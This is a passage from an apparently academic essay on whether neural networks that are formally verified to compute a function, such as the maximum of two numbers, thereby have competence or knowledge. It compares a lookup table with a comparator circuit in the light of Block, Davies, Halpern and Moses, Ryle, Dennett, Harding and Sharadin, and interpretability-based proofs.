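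One objection is that Block was merely changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processing. He answered with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. People who learn how Jones does it stop treating the games as evidence of his intelligence, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. Block claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as the machine's, are not enough for intelligence. He allowed that Martians might process information very differently from humans and still be intelligent.

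*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about conversation, the argument cannot distinguish the table from the comparator, because the two give identical answers.

Block's argument does not show that the comparator has any competence either. He thought his machine lacked a "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, though he admitted he could not say much about what this richness was. A comparator presumably lacks it too. To explain what the comparator has that the table lacks, we need a narrower account of what it takes to have a particular rule.

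### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. For Quine, a rule guides behaviour if it helps to cause the behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it.

He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different systems of grammar. The rules differ, but both systems count exactly the same sentences as grammatical, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, who conform to the rules without being guided by them, as a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies.

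A proof that a system meets a specification shows that its outputs are correct for every input it covers, but gives no reason to favour one rule over another that produces the same outputs. The formulas x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) both return the maximum, so both fit the table and the comparator, as does any other rule that returns the maximum.

Quine was criticising Chomsky, who held that speakers follow rules they cannot state. Chomsky thought that even if two grammars allow the same sentences, one could still be the right one because speakers have it unconsciously in mind. Quine asked what evidence could show this. He argued that asking speakers which grammar was theirs would not help, because linguists themselves did not yet know what the question meant. He allowed that the question might have an answer, since speakers might, for instance, be disposed to accept some transformations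 of a sentence and not others, but he wanted linguists to state their criteria.

Chomsky replied, in essence, that every science must choose between theories that fit the same data. He argued that linguists can draw on other evidence, such as how children learn different languages, and are entitled to treat the best theory as true of the speaker. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that this reply was adequate, but disagrees with that consensus. King prefers an approach from the philosopher Michael Devitt that takes Quine's criticisms seriously without giving up generative grammar.

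Chomsky's reply is easier to defend for a neural network than for a speaker, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a network, change a single weight, and run it again. They still need to know what to look for, which is the question Quine wanted linguists to answer.

### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, and Martin Davies developed it. Wright (1986) describes two ways to understand the idea that speakers tacitly know a theory of meaning for their language. One is that they implicitly believe the theory's axioms. The other, which Evans chose, is that the axioms describe their dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean.

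His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical blog post, sets out three theories that assign the same meanings to all of them:

- **List:** 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- **Words and a rule:** ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for how a name and a predicate combine, making 21.
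- **Words only:** ten axioms for the names and ten for the predicates, with the method of combination written into each predicate's axiom, making 20.

Explicitly knowing one of these theories would be very different from knowing another, but a speaker's understanding of the 100 sentences fits all three. Evans suggested looking at how speakers gain and lose that understanding. Suppose an injury makes someone forget what "bald" means. The person will stop understanding all ten sentences that contain the word if one internal state underlies all its uses, but there is no reason to expect them to lose all ten together if they stored each sentence separately.

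The same test separates the table from the comparator:

| System | Damage | Pairs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Someone deletes the entry for 200 and 57 | 1 |
| Comparator | The part for the leading digit always reports a tie | 16,384 |
| Comparator | The switch sticks and always passes x1 | 32,640 |

The 32,640 pairs are exactly those in which x2 is larger. Each of the 16,384 pairs has one number below 128 and one that is at least 128. For example, 200 and 100 differ in their leading binary digit. Without that digit, 200 becomes 72, so the comparator wrongly returns 100.

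### A table that fails in rows

Davies found a counterexample to the damage test. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Shared supplies of nutrients keep the cells alive. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets every sentence containing one name. Someone who had lost a single state for that name would show the same pattern, even though the first speaker's knowledge is still a list.

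A computer could have the same fault. If each row of the 8-bit table has its own power line, cutting the line for x1 = 200 loses 256 pairs at once. These pairs fail together only because of the wiring, which would be the same whatever answers the table contained.

Davies therefore added a test of revision, based on how the system changes when it receives new information. If the speaker with the grid learns that "John" really refers to someone else, each of ten cells needs a separate correction, whereas a speaker with a single state for the name needs only one. Revision also distinguishes the theories with 20 and 21 axioms. A change in how names and predicates combine requires one correction if a single axiom covers combination, and ten if each predicate has its own version.

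An engineer only has to reverse the switch to make the comparator return the smaller number instead of the larger. Making the same change to the table requires rewriting 65,280 entries, all except the 256 in which the two numbers are equal.

The blog post questions whether this solves the problem, since someone might invent a version of the nutrient story that covers revision. For example, a maintenance program could monitor the table and, whenever an engineer changed one entry, rewrite all the others to match. The table's answers would then change together, although they were still stored separately. But the program would need a general method of calculating the new entries, so it would be natural to conclude that the table and the program together contain the rule, even though the table alone does not.

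### Three grades of rule knowledge

Davies (1990) placed tacit knowledge between two other relations to a rule, as Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains:

- **Conformity:** the system's inputs and outputs match the rule, whatever produces them.
- **Tacit knowledge:** the system does not state the rule, but it has an internal causal structure that corresponds to it.
- **Explicit knowledge:** the system contains a statement of the rule and consults it to produce its outputs.

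The table only conforms to the rule for the maximum. It lists every answer but not the rule itself. The comparator is a plausible case of tacit knowledge, and a program that read and carried out a stored instruction to return the larger number would have explicit knowledge.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. Its processing must also be causally systematic, meaning that when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single internal mechanism must produce them all. Finally, the inputs that fit the pattern must share a physical property that engages this mechanism. Davies called this property syntactic, although it has nothing to do with grammar.

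The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) seems to satisfy all three conditions. Its inputs and outputs represent numbers. Whenever x1 is larger, x1 − x2 is positive and activates the same ReLU. If that ReLU fails and outputs zero, the network returns x2 for every pair, which is wrong whenever x1 is larger.

One difficulty is that a lookup table also has a shared mechanism, the circuit that finds the right entry, and every answer depends on it. If any shared mechanism were enough for tacit knowledge, the table would have it too. The best response is that Davies's condition requires the mechanism to explain the particular pattern in the outputs. The same search circuit would work equally well in a table of minimums or random numbers, so it cannot explain why the outputs follow the rule for the maximum.

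### Davies's objection to networks, and Budding's reply

Davies himself denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. In such a network, many units together represent each item, and the pattern of activity varies with context. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may have no property in common, and in that case nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both phrases. The third condition then fails, and so does the second as a result.

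Budding argues that this condition is too strict for language models. These models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She therefore requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings, which she thinks is enough to guide them to the same mechanism.

However, closeness between inputs is a weaker guarantee of the same treatment than a shared property is. Image classifiers often give different answers to two almost identical images. A robustness proof could rule out different answers within a stated distance, but it would not show that a single mechanism had produced the matching answers.

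As evidence of causal systematicity, Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues on how language models store facts. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it could no longer correctly complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored parts of the activity to find which ones brought back the correct answer. Certain components in the middle layers seemed especially important.

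Next, they changed the weights of one such component to link the Eiffel Tower to a different city. If each sentence had a separate mechanism, the change would affect only the edited sentence. If one mechanism handled the fact in general, paraphrases would change too, while unrelated facts would stay the same. The results mostly fit the second pattern. After an edit that linked the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

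Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some altered unrelated facts. She discusses results for only one early model, GPT-J. She also cites a replication by Hase and colleagues, who found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the place where the tracing method had located the fact. An edit may therefore override a fact without changing the structure that originally produced the answer.

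The experiment also tests individual facts rather than general rules. A table could pass the same test with one entry for the Eiffel Tower's location and an index that sent every paraphrase to it. The results are evidence that the model did not memorise each sentence separately, but they do not show that it has a single structure for a rule like the maximum of two numbers, which determines the answer even for pairs that nobody has stored.

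### The argument from size

The most practical reply to the table example is that large tables don't fit inside small systems. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2^64 pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At four bytes per answer, a complete table would need about 74 million terabytes. A comparator needs only 32 stages for the same task, up from eight for 8-bit numbers. If a verifier proves that a network of a few megabytes returns the maximum for every pair, the network cannot be a table of the answers.

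The conclusion depends on the network's size, since a network can be a table. Combining two 8-bit inputs as n = 256 × x1 + x2 gives every pair its own whole number. For any whole number k, the expression

ReLU(n − k + 1) − 2 × ReLU(n − k) + ReLU(n − k − 1)

equals 1 when n = k and 0 for every other whole number n. Multiplying it by the stored answer for pair k, and adding the results for all 65,536 pairs, reproduces the table. This network has three ReLUs for each entry, and removing those three damages one answer. The same design for 32-bit numbers would need more than 5 × 10^19 ReLUs.

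More generally, a table stores its answers separately, so each entry needs at least one part of its own. A network with a million parameters has too few parts for this, so any correct network of that size must use the same parameters for many inputs. If every answer depends on at least one parameter, some parameter must affect the answers for at least 1.8 × 10^13 pairs.

A proof that a network is correct can provide evidence about what happens inside it, even though the proof covers only its outputs. Test results are much weaker evidence, because a network that gives correct answers to 1,000 test pairs might have stored exactly those answers, which would take very little space. A proof for all 2^64 pairs excludes that possibility.

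However, the specification has to demand many different answers, and robustness specifications often don't. A program could store the 60,000 MNIST training images with their labels, and give any image within ε of a stored one the same label. As long as no image is that close to two stored images with different labels, the program meets every robustness specification around the training set. At one byte per pixel, the images take up about 47 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the image classifier VGG-16 in single precision. A system proved robust around known images could therefore still be a lookup table of ordinary size.

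The collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu are far smaller than the table they were meant to replace, so they can't store all of its entries separately. But the properties that Katz and colleagues proved don't require the networks to reproduce the table, and a network that always gave the same advisory would satisfy some of them.

Block also considered the objection that his machine would be too large to build. He cited an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of these make sense. A conversation of 100 sentences then has (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. His opponents claimed that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and a claim about what a concept means must also hold for machines that could never be built.

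Block's opponents could change their definition to require sensible replies without an explosive search. Block answered that this would concede his main point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. The argument from size also concedes this point, because it combines correct behaviour with a fact about the system's construction, its number of parts, to rule out one way of lacking competence. It does not show that correct behaviour alone is enough for competence. Someone who asks about a particular trained network can still use the argument, even if Block is right about the concept.

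### A patchwork of partial rules

A system that is too small to hold a complete table need not use a single rule, because many structures lie between the two. For example, a system that compares two 32-bit numbers could start with their leading eight bits. If these differ, it returns the number with the larger leading part. If they match, it sends the remaining 24 bits of each number to one of 256 separate comparators, chosen by the shared leading bits.

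This system always returns the maximum. It has 6,152 comparison stages, compared with 32 in a single comparator, but it is still far smaller than a table of 74 exabytes. If one of the 256 comparators breaks, the damage affects only pairs in which both numbers start with the digits that comparator handles, or one in 65,536 of all pairs. The system has no single mechanism for the whole task, so by Davies's standard it tacitly knows 257 narrower rules.

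Block described a similar mixture for conversation. A machine that needed to do only as well as most people might combine a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. When a user mentioned their father, for example, it asked what else came to mind about him. A proof that every output was correct would rule out most such tricks, because they make mistakes, but it could not rule out the 256 comparators, which make none.

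A network close to the smallest size that can do the task has little capacity for a patchwork of separate rules, but engineers usually train networks much larger than the task requires. To tell whether one of these larger networks uses a single rule or a patchwork, researchers have to examine its mechanism.

A system that relies on a patchwork of routines may still be competent. Many people multiply single digits from memory and larger numbers by a written procedure, and they still count as knowing how to multiply. A patchwork matters more when people expect the system to work on inputs the proof does not cover. A single comparator suggests how to extend the system to 40-bit numbers, but separate routines for different ranges may not.

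### Whether "knowledge" is the right word

Even if a system has one causal structure for a rule, calling this knowledge may be a mistake. Evans denied that tacit knowledge was the same kind of state as ordinary knowledge or belief. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes Wright's version of his example. A rat that has fallen ill after eating a food avoids it afterwards. A person who believes the same food is poisonous can also warn their family, or take small doses to build up a tolerance. The belief can serve any number of purposes because it combines with other beliefs and desires, while the rat's state serves only one. A speaker's tacit grasp of grammar is like the rat's state, because it helps only in using language.

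The blog post goes further and concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". Speakers need not have the concepts that a theory of meaning uses, and the states the theory describes give them no reasons for anything. Tests of damage and revision can show which theory best matches the causal structure, but in the author's view a match doesn't make that structure knowledge.

*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* points out that crediting a soap bubble with knowing calculus, or praising someone who falls over for mastering the laws of gravity, would sound like a joke. It suggests that knowledge explains behaviour, and that falling over involuntarily isn't behaviour. A comparator is harder to classify because its engineers designed it to produce the right outputs, but it does nothing that would count as acting for a reason.

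According to the blog post, Wright also questioned whether structures of this kind have anything to do with meaning, since they might respond only to the form of a sentence. Similarly, a comparator responds to patterns of binary digits, and the same circuit could compare ages, prices or the codes for letters of the alphabet. Whether its output is a maximum or the later of two letters depends on how people use it.

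Budding acknowledges the dispute over the word "knowledge" but sets it aside, because she is interested in how a model's internal structures explain and predict its behaviour. This is reasonable for many claims about competence. If competence can be an ability, a structure that produces correct answers for a whole class of inputs may be enough, whether or not it counts as knowledge. But claiming that the system knows which number is larger, in the way a person does, requires evidence that the system can use the result for other purposes.

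By this standard, the language model in Meng and colleagues' experiment does better than the comparator. The comparator's rule contributes only to choosing an output from two numbers. The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower also affected the model's answer about what people would pass on a walk, so that fact was less isolated than the states Evans described. Yet a verifier can easily prove the comparator correct on every input, which it cannot easily do for the language model.

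## Accounts on which meeting the specification is enough

On some accounts, a system can have knowledge or ability without a particular kind of internal structure. Computer scientists have a definition of knowledge under which a proof about a system's outputs can be enough to show that it knows something, and some philosophers hold that ability depends only on what a system would do.

### Knowledge in distributed systems

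When a computer sends a packet of data, engineers say that it "knows" the packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, and can then safely delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave this way of talking an exact meaning. They consider every situation that could arise and assign each processor a view in each one, which is the information it has there. If v(s) is the processor's view in situation s, then

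the processor knows a fact in s if the fact is true in every situation s′ with v(s′) = v(s).

On one account, a system knows whatever is true in all the situations it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) developed this account in their book *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

The definition can be used to prove things about computer networks. In a standard puzzle, two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and they communicate through a messenger who may be captured. Suppose their plan is correct, meaning that neither ever attacks alone. General A decides using only what A has seen, so if A attacks, A would also attack in every situation that looks the same to A. Since the plan is correct, B attacks in all of those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same is true of B, and repeating the argument shows that each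 knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that messages that might be lost can never produce this endless series. So if the generals stay put when no message gets through, they never attack under a correct plan.

### From a proof to knowledge

The first step of that argument, from a plan's correctness to what a general knows, also works for a verified network. For whole numbers x1 and x2, the network

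ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

outputs 1 if x1 is larger and 0 otherwise. Suppose its possible situations are the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers and its view is its own output. A verifier has proved that it outputs 1 only when x1 is larger. Whenever it outputs 1, the situations it cannot distinguish from the actual one are all the pairs for which it outputs 1. By the proof, x1 is larger in every one of them. The network therefore knows that x1 is larger.

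The converse also holds. If the network knows that x1 is larger whenever it outputs 1, then x1 must be larger whenever it outputs 1, since only truths can be known. So the specification and the claim about knowledge are equivalent, and verifying one establishes the other.

Testing could not do the same. Suppose a network wrongly outputs 1 when x1 is 57 and x2 is 200, but is right about every other pair. Random tests would probably miss that pair. Yet on this account the network never knows that x1 is larger, even in the 32,640 cases where it correctly outputs 1, because it gives the same output in the case where it is wrong.

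What a system knows also depends on which inputs its output distinguishes. A network that returns the larger of two numbers outputs 200 for both (200, 57) and (57, 200). If we take its output as its view, the network knows that the larger number is 200 but not whether it was the first or second input.

Roboticists used a similar definition to design machines. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, objected to the common view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence stating the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. His situated-automata approach instead defines knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that knowledge in this sense can obey the standard logical laws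 even if the machine stores no formulas. An overview of their work, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, describes how they compiled a specification into a digital machine that meets it and contains no symbolic expressions.

### Knowing everything the input implies

The derivation depends on treating the output as the network's view. Halpern and Moses allow other choices, including the contents of a processor's memory and its complete history, and think the right one depends on the application. They say there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to what it means for a processor to know something.

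If the view includes the input, a system counts as knowing far too much. A system that has received 200 and 57 can distinguish this pair from every other pair, so it counts as knowing that 200 is larger before it computes anything, even if it then outputs the wrong answer. Likewise, a computer that receives the product of two large primes immediately counts as knowing both factors, although finding them may be infeasible for any computer. This is a case of logical omniscience, in which a system knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows.

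Halpern and Moses note that a system whose view never changes still knows every fact that is true in all possible situations. A system that always outputs 1 thus knows that neither input exceeds 1, provided that its specification covers only inputs between 0 and 1. If engineers widen the precondition to allow inputs above 1, the system loses this knowledge although nothing in it has changed.

Halpern and Moses accept these results. They attribute knowledge to a processor from the outside, and the processor need not be aware of that knowledge or compute it. This is reasonable for proving what a plan can achieve, because a processor without the necessary information cannot act correctly however well it calculates. But competence at finding the larger of two numbers is mostly the ability to compute, which this kind of knowledge leaves out when the processor's view includes the input.

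### Algorithmic knowledge

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) repaired the definition of knowledge by requiring a system to compute what it knows. The paper divides the system's state into data and an algorithm. Given the data and a question about whether the system knows a fact, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The system has algorithmic knowledge of the fact if the answer is "Yes". In blackjack, an expert and a novice may see the same cards but know different things, because they use different algorithms.

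Halpern and colleagues make the algorithm that a system actually uses part of its state, because the existence of a suitable algorithm is not enough for the system to know an answer. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right. A person who could run either program would still not know the answer without knowing which to run.

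An algorithm may also answer "Yes" wrongly, in which case the system has only a false belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. For the network that compares two numbers, let the data be the input pair, and let outputs of 1 and 0 mean "Yes" and "No" to whether x1 is larger. Proving that both outputs are always right then proves that the algorithm is sound for this question. On this account, the network gains the knowledge by running, so receiving the input is no longer enough. It also need not know other facts that follow from the pair, such as whether the sum is even.

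Without a proof, an algorithm's "Yes" is only evidence that a fact is true. Halpern and Pucella (2005) show in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that even a very reliable algorithm's "Yes" may not make a fact probable, because the probability also depends on how common the fact is. Suppose an algorithm is wrong 1% of the time and the fact is true in one situation in 1,000. In 100,000 situations it gives 99 correct "Yes" answers and 999 incorrect ones, so a "Yes" is right only about 9% of the time. A statistical certificate of 99% accuracy would therefore not support a claim that the system knows the fact whenever it answers "Yes".

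Algorithmic knowledge solves the problem of omniscience but puts no condition on how the algorithm works. A lookup table is an algorithm, and a correct one is sound. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the algorithm captures "knowing how" and the data "knowing that", but they acknowledge that the division between the two is partly a matter of choice. A cryptographic key, for example, can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. Similarly, the table's 65,536 entries can count as data, meaning many separate facts, or as part of the algorithm, meaning a way of comparing numbers. The distinction therefore doesn't clearly separate the table from the comparator, the circuit that compares two numbers digit by digit.

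### Ryle on knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known account of ability as a disposition in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He denied that an intelligent action needs a hidden act of thinking behind it. For Ryle, knowing how to play chess is being disposed to make sensible moves in a wide range of positions, including positions that never come up. One brilliant move could be luck, and no finite record of games covers every position. A proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs comes much closer to establishing such a disposition, because it establishes what the system would do in every case the specification covers.

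However, Ryle did not think that reliably correct behaviour was enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but he said that we do not call either intelligent. An intelligent performer also applies standards to its own performance. It notices and corrects its mistakes, learns from examples, and does better next time. Ryle distinguished such skills from habits, in which each performance copies the last.

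A proof about a single task covers only part of what Ryle required. Someone who knows how to compare numbers can also put ten of them in order and spot an error in another person's list, but a network that only returns the larger of two numbers cannot do either. If its weights are fixed and it has no memory, it also cannot learn from its performance, and a proof that treats it as an unchanging function assumes that it does not learn.

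These further requirements still concern behaviour, so a specification could in principle include them by describing how the system responds to corrections and how later answers depend on earlier ones. Block's objection would still apply, because a large enough table of whole interaction histories could meet this richer specification. A follower of Ryle must either count that table as knowing how or admit that something besides dispositions matters.

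### Dennett's stances and Newell's knowledge level

Daniel Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour across many situations from what he called the intentional stance. They take this stance when they work out what it would be rational for the system to do given certain beliefs and goals. For example, people can often anticipate a chess computer's move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, from which people predict behaviour using the laws of physics, and the design stance, from which they use what the system's parts are meant to do. According to Michels (2024), in *Zerilli*, the philosopher John Zerilli has used Dennett's theory to explain the decisions of AI systems.

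A finite record leaves open whether predictions that treat a system as having beliefs and desires will keep succeeding, but a proof can settle this for every input it covers. If a network meets the strong specification of the maximum, anyone who treats it as wanting to report the larger number and knowing which number that is will always predict its output correctly.

Predictive success can be too easy to achieve, though. Dennett considered a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is and so never moves. He excluded it because talk of wanting adds no predictive power to what people already know about lecterns. The same reasoning could also exclude the comparator and the table, because once the specification states that the output is the larger number, nobody needs to attribute beliefs or goals to them to predict it. The intentional stance is more useful for a system with a varied repertoire,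 such as a model that writes programs, but specifying and verifying everything such a system does is much harder.

The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a related view in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He described a system by its goals, its possible actions and its knowledge, and assumed that it chooses actions it knows will achieve its goals. In his account, knowledge is whatever one has to attribute to the system for its behaviour to follow from this assumption. How the system stores that knowledge belongs to a lower level of description. A specification also leaves out the mechanism, so a proof can show that a description in Newell's terms fits the system's behaviour on every input the specification covers.

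But several such descriptions may fit equally well. A system that returns the larger number could have the goal of reporting the larger number and know which one it is. It could also have the goal of reporting the smaller number and always be wrong about which one that is. Both descriptions predict every output, so neither the outputs nor a proof about them can show that the system knows anything rather than being consistently mistaken. Observing other behaviour might help, for instance if the system can also put numbers in order.

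### Succeeding on purpose

Machine learning researchers often define a capability by success alone. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model if the probability of a correct solution exceeds a threshold δ. It adds that exceeding δ ensures that the model has the "intrinsic features" needed to solve the task. Reliable success alone does not establish this further claim about what produces the answers.

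Sifakis's replacement test is also purely behavioural. One system can replace another if it succeeds on every input where the other succeeds. A system proved to succeed on every input can therefore replace any system at that task, including a human expert. Sifakis presents the test as a way to compare systems' abilities whether or not they are intelligent. Under this test, the table and the comparator are equivalent unless speed is part of the criterion for success.

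Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that reliable success is not enough, because a model may succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will answer correctly without adding. They also cite McCoy and colleagues' work on BERT, an early language model that seemed good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse on examples where those shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

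Harding and Sharadin hold that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when its output is best explained as directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing output words. For convenience, they call being directed at a task "trying", but they do not assume that models have intentions.

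One proposed behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. A model that adds should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "+" becomes "plus".

A proof of a strong specification can replace this test. Let g(x) be the right answer for input x, and suppose a verifier has proved that the system's output f(x) equals g(x) for every covered x. Then for any two covered inputs x and x′,

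f(x) = f(x′) if and only if g(x) = g(x′).

The output changes exactly when the right answer changes, so the system passes the test if "relevant" changes are those that alter the right answer. A robustness proof shows only that small changes to the input don't affect the output, not that the output changes when the right answer does.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, meeting a strong and faithful specification is very good evidence of ability on the inputs the specification covers. The definition requires success under only one set of background conditions, so a proof for a single prompt can establish an ability. A counterexample under that prompt does not refute the ability, because the model might succeed with a different prompt. The definition also fits what verifiers prove, since Harding and Sharadin treat a model as the function that its weights and structure determine, not as the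 hardware that runs it.

A proof that a model never does something is weaker evidence that it cannot do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model alone still has it. They admit that training is a harder case. If training ensured that a model never tried to produce hate speech under any conditions, people would probably say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest amending their account to count only actions the model has some real chance of performing.

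The phrase "best explained" is the more serious difficulty for anyone relying on a proof about outputs. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that finding the best explanation may require examining the model's internal representations. If it does, correct outputs are not sufficient on their account.

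### What the accounts imply about the lookup table

Harding and Sharadin discuss a case similar to the lookup table in a footnote about Kevin, an imaginary expert on Chinese vases. If Kevin has memorised which of the vases in a test are forgeries, his perfect score does not show that he can detect forgeries. But if he has memorised every Ming vase there is, they think it fair to say that he can. By the same reasoning, a table with an entry for every pair of 8-bit numbers has the ability to find the larger of the two.

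Limiting the work a system may do would not exclude the lookup table either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given limits on work and input. Looking up an entry takes little work, because someone did the rest of the work when they filled in the table.

The different accounts have these consequences for the table and the comparator:

| Account | What it requires | Table | Comparator |
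|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic, with the output as the view | The fact is true whenever the system gives that output | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic knowledge | An algorithm with correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| Ryle | Many related dispositions, including self-correction | No | No |
| Dennett and Newell | Behaviour that beliefs and goals help to predict | Same as comparator | Same as table |
| Harding and Sharadin, using the behavioural test | Reliable success when directed at the task | Yes | Yes |
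| Davies | One mechanism behind the whole pattern of answers | No | Plausibly yes |

Only Davies's causal account distinguishes between the two systems. Its supporters and opponents can still agree on every fact about them, including that both give identical answers and that damage affects them differently. No further experiment would show which system really has the competence, so the remaining dispute is about what "competence" means.

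Whether to call a system competent becomes a dispute about facts when someone uses the word to predict something that the proof does not cover. A person who hears that a system is competent at comparing numbers may expect that an engineer could extend it to 9-bit numbers by adding one stage, or reverse its rule with one change. These expectations are right for the comparator and wrong for the table. Calling the table "able to find the larger of two 8-bit numbers" avoids the first mistake by stating the range, much as Harding and Sharadin distinguish an ability in a particular setting from a general one. A reader could still wrongly expect that one change would reverse the table's rule.

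The choice of word also matters if competence is supposed to explain correct performance. The comparator's own circuit explains why all its answers follow a single rule, but the table's answers have to be explained by whoever filled it in or the program they used.

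## Proofs about the mechanism inside a network

On Davies's account, competence depends on how a system produces its answers, which a proof about outputs doesn't show. But a verifier can also reason about the numbers inside a network, because the weights determine those numbers as exactly as they determine the output. A specification can therefore include how the network must reach its answer as well as what the answer must be.

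### Swapping values between two runs

The maximum network computes r = ReLU(x1 − x2) and returns x2 + r. This looks like a two-step algorithm that finds how much x1 exceeds x2, counting zero if it doesn't, and then adds that excess to x2. The comparator also returns the maximum of every pair, but it uses a different algorithm, which determines which number is larger and then returns that number.

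An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces an internal value, here r, with the value it had on another input, the source. The value of r is 0 on the base (0.3, 0.8) and 0.5 on the source (0.9, 0.4). Putting the source's r into the base run gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The first algorithm gives the same result when its excess is swapped in the same way. In the second algorithm, the swap would carry over the decision that x1 is larger, so the result would be the base's x1, 0.3. The network therefore follows the first algorithm.

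The matching specification covers every base input x and source input x′. It requires the network, with r set to its value on x′, to give the same output on x as the algorithm with the excess set to its value on x′. The proof takes one line, since both return x2 + max(0, x1′ − x2′). Quine asked what evidence could favour one of two grammars that allow the same sentences. For networks, swapping in an internal value from another input can provide such evidence.

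Researchers call an algorithm that passes all such tests a causal abstraction of the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines a faithful interpretation only relative to an alignment, which maps each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. Large networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate matches by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers usually try only a sample of swaps, which makes the result a test rather than a proof. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory also does not specify which swaps to try.

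### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how trained networks work to prove how accurate they are. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

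Each transformer has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to every number in the sequence and passes on a weighted average of information about them. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. For the sequence 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 receives about 53% of the weight, so the model outputs 41. The order of the numbers and the route that bypasses the head have almost no effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small.

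These proofs have two parts: a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy of any network the program is run on. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. Researchers use an explanation of how the network works only to choose which calculations the program can skip. If the explanation is wrong, the proof still holds, but b will be low.

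The simplest program runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy at great cost. A cheaper one uses the fact that attention forms weighted averages. To establish that the network is right about 5, 20, 41, 12, it is enough to check sequences made from 41, 12 and only one of the other two numbers. The program therefore needs to consider combinations of three numbers and not four. Still cheaper programs consider only pairs. They rely on the rest of the explanation, for example by treating all numbers far enough below the largest as if they were the most harmful of them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

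| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
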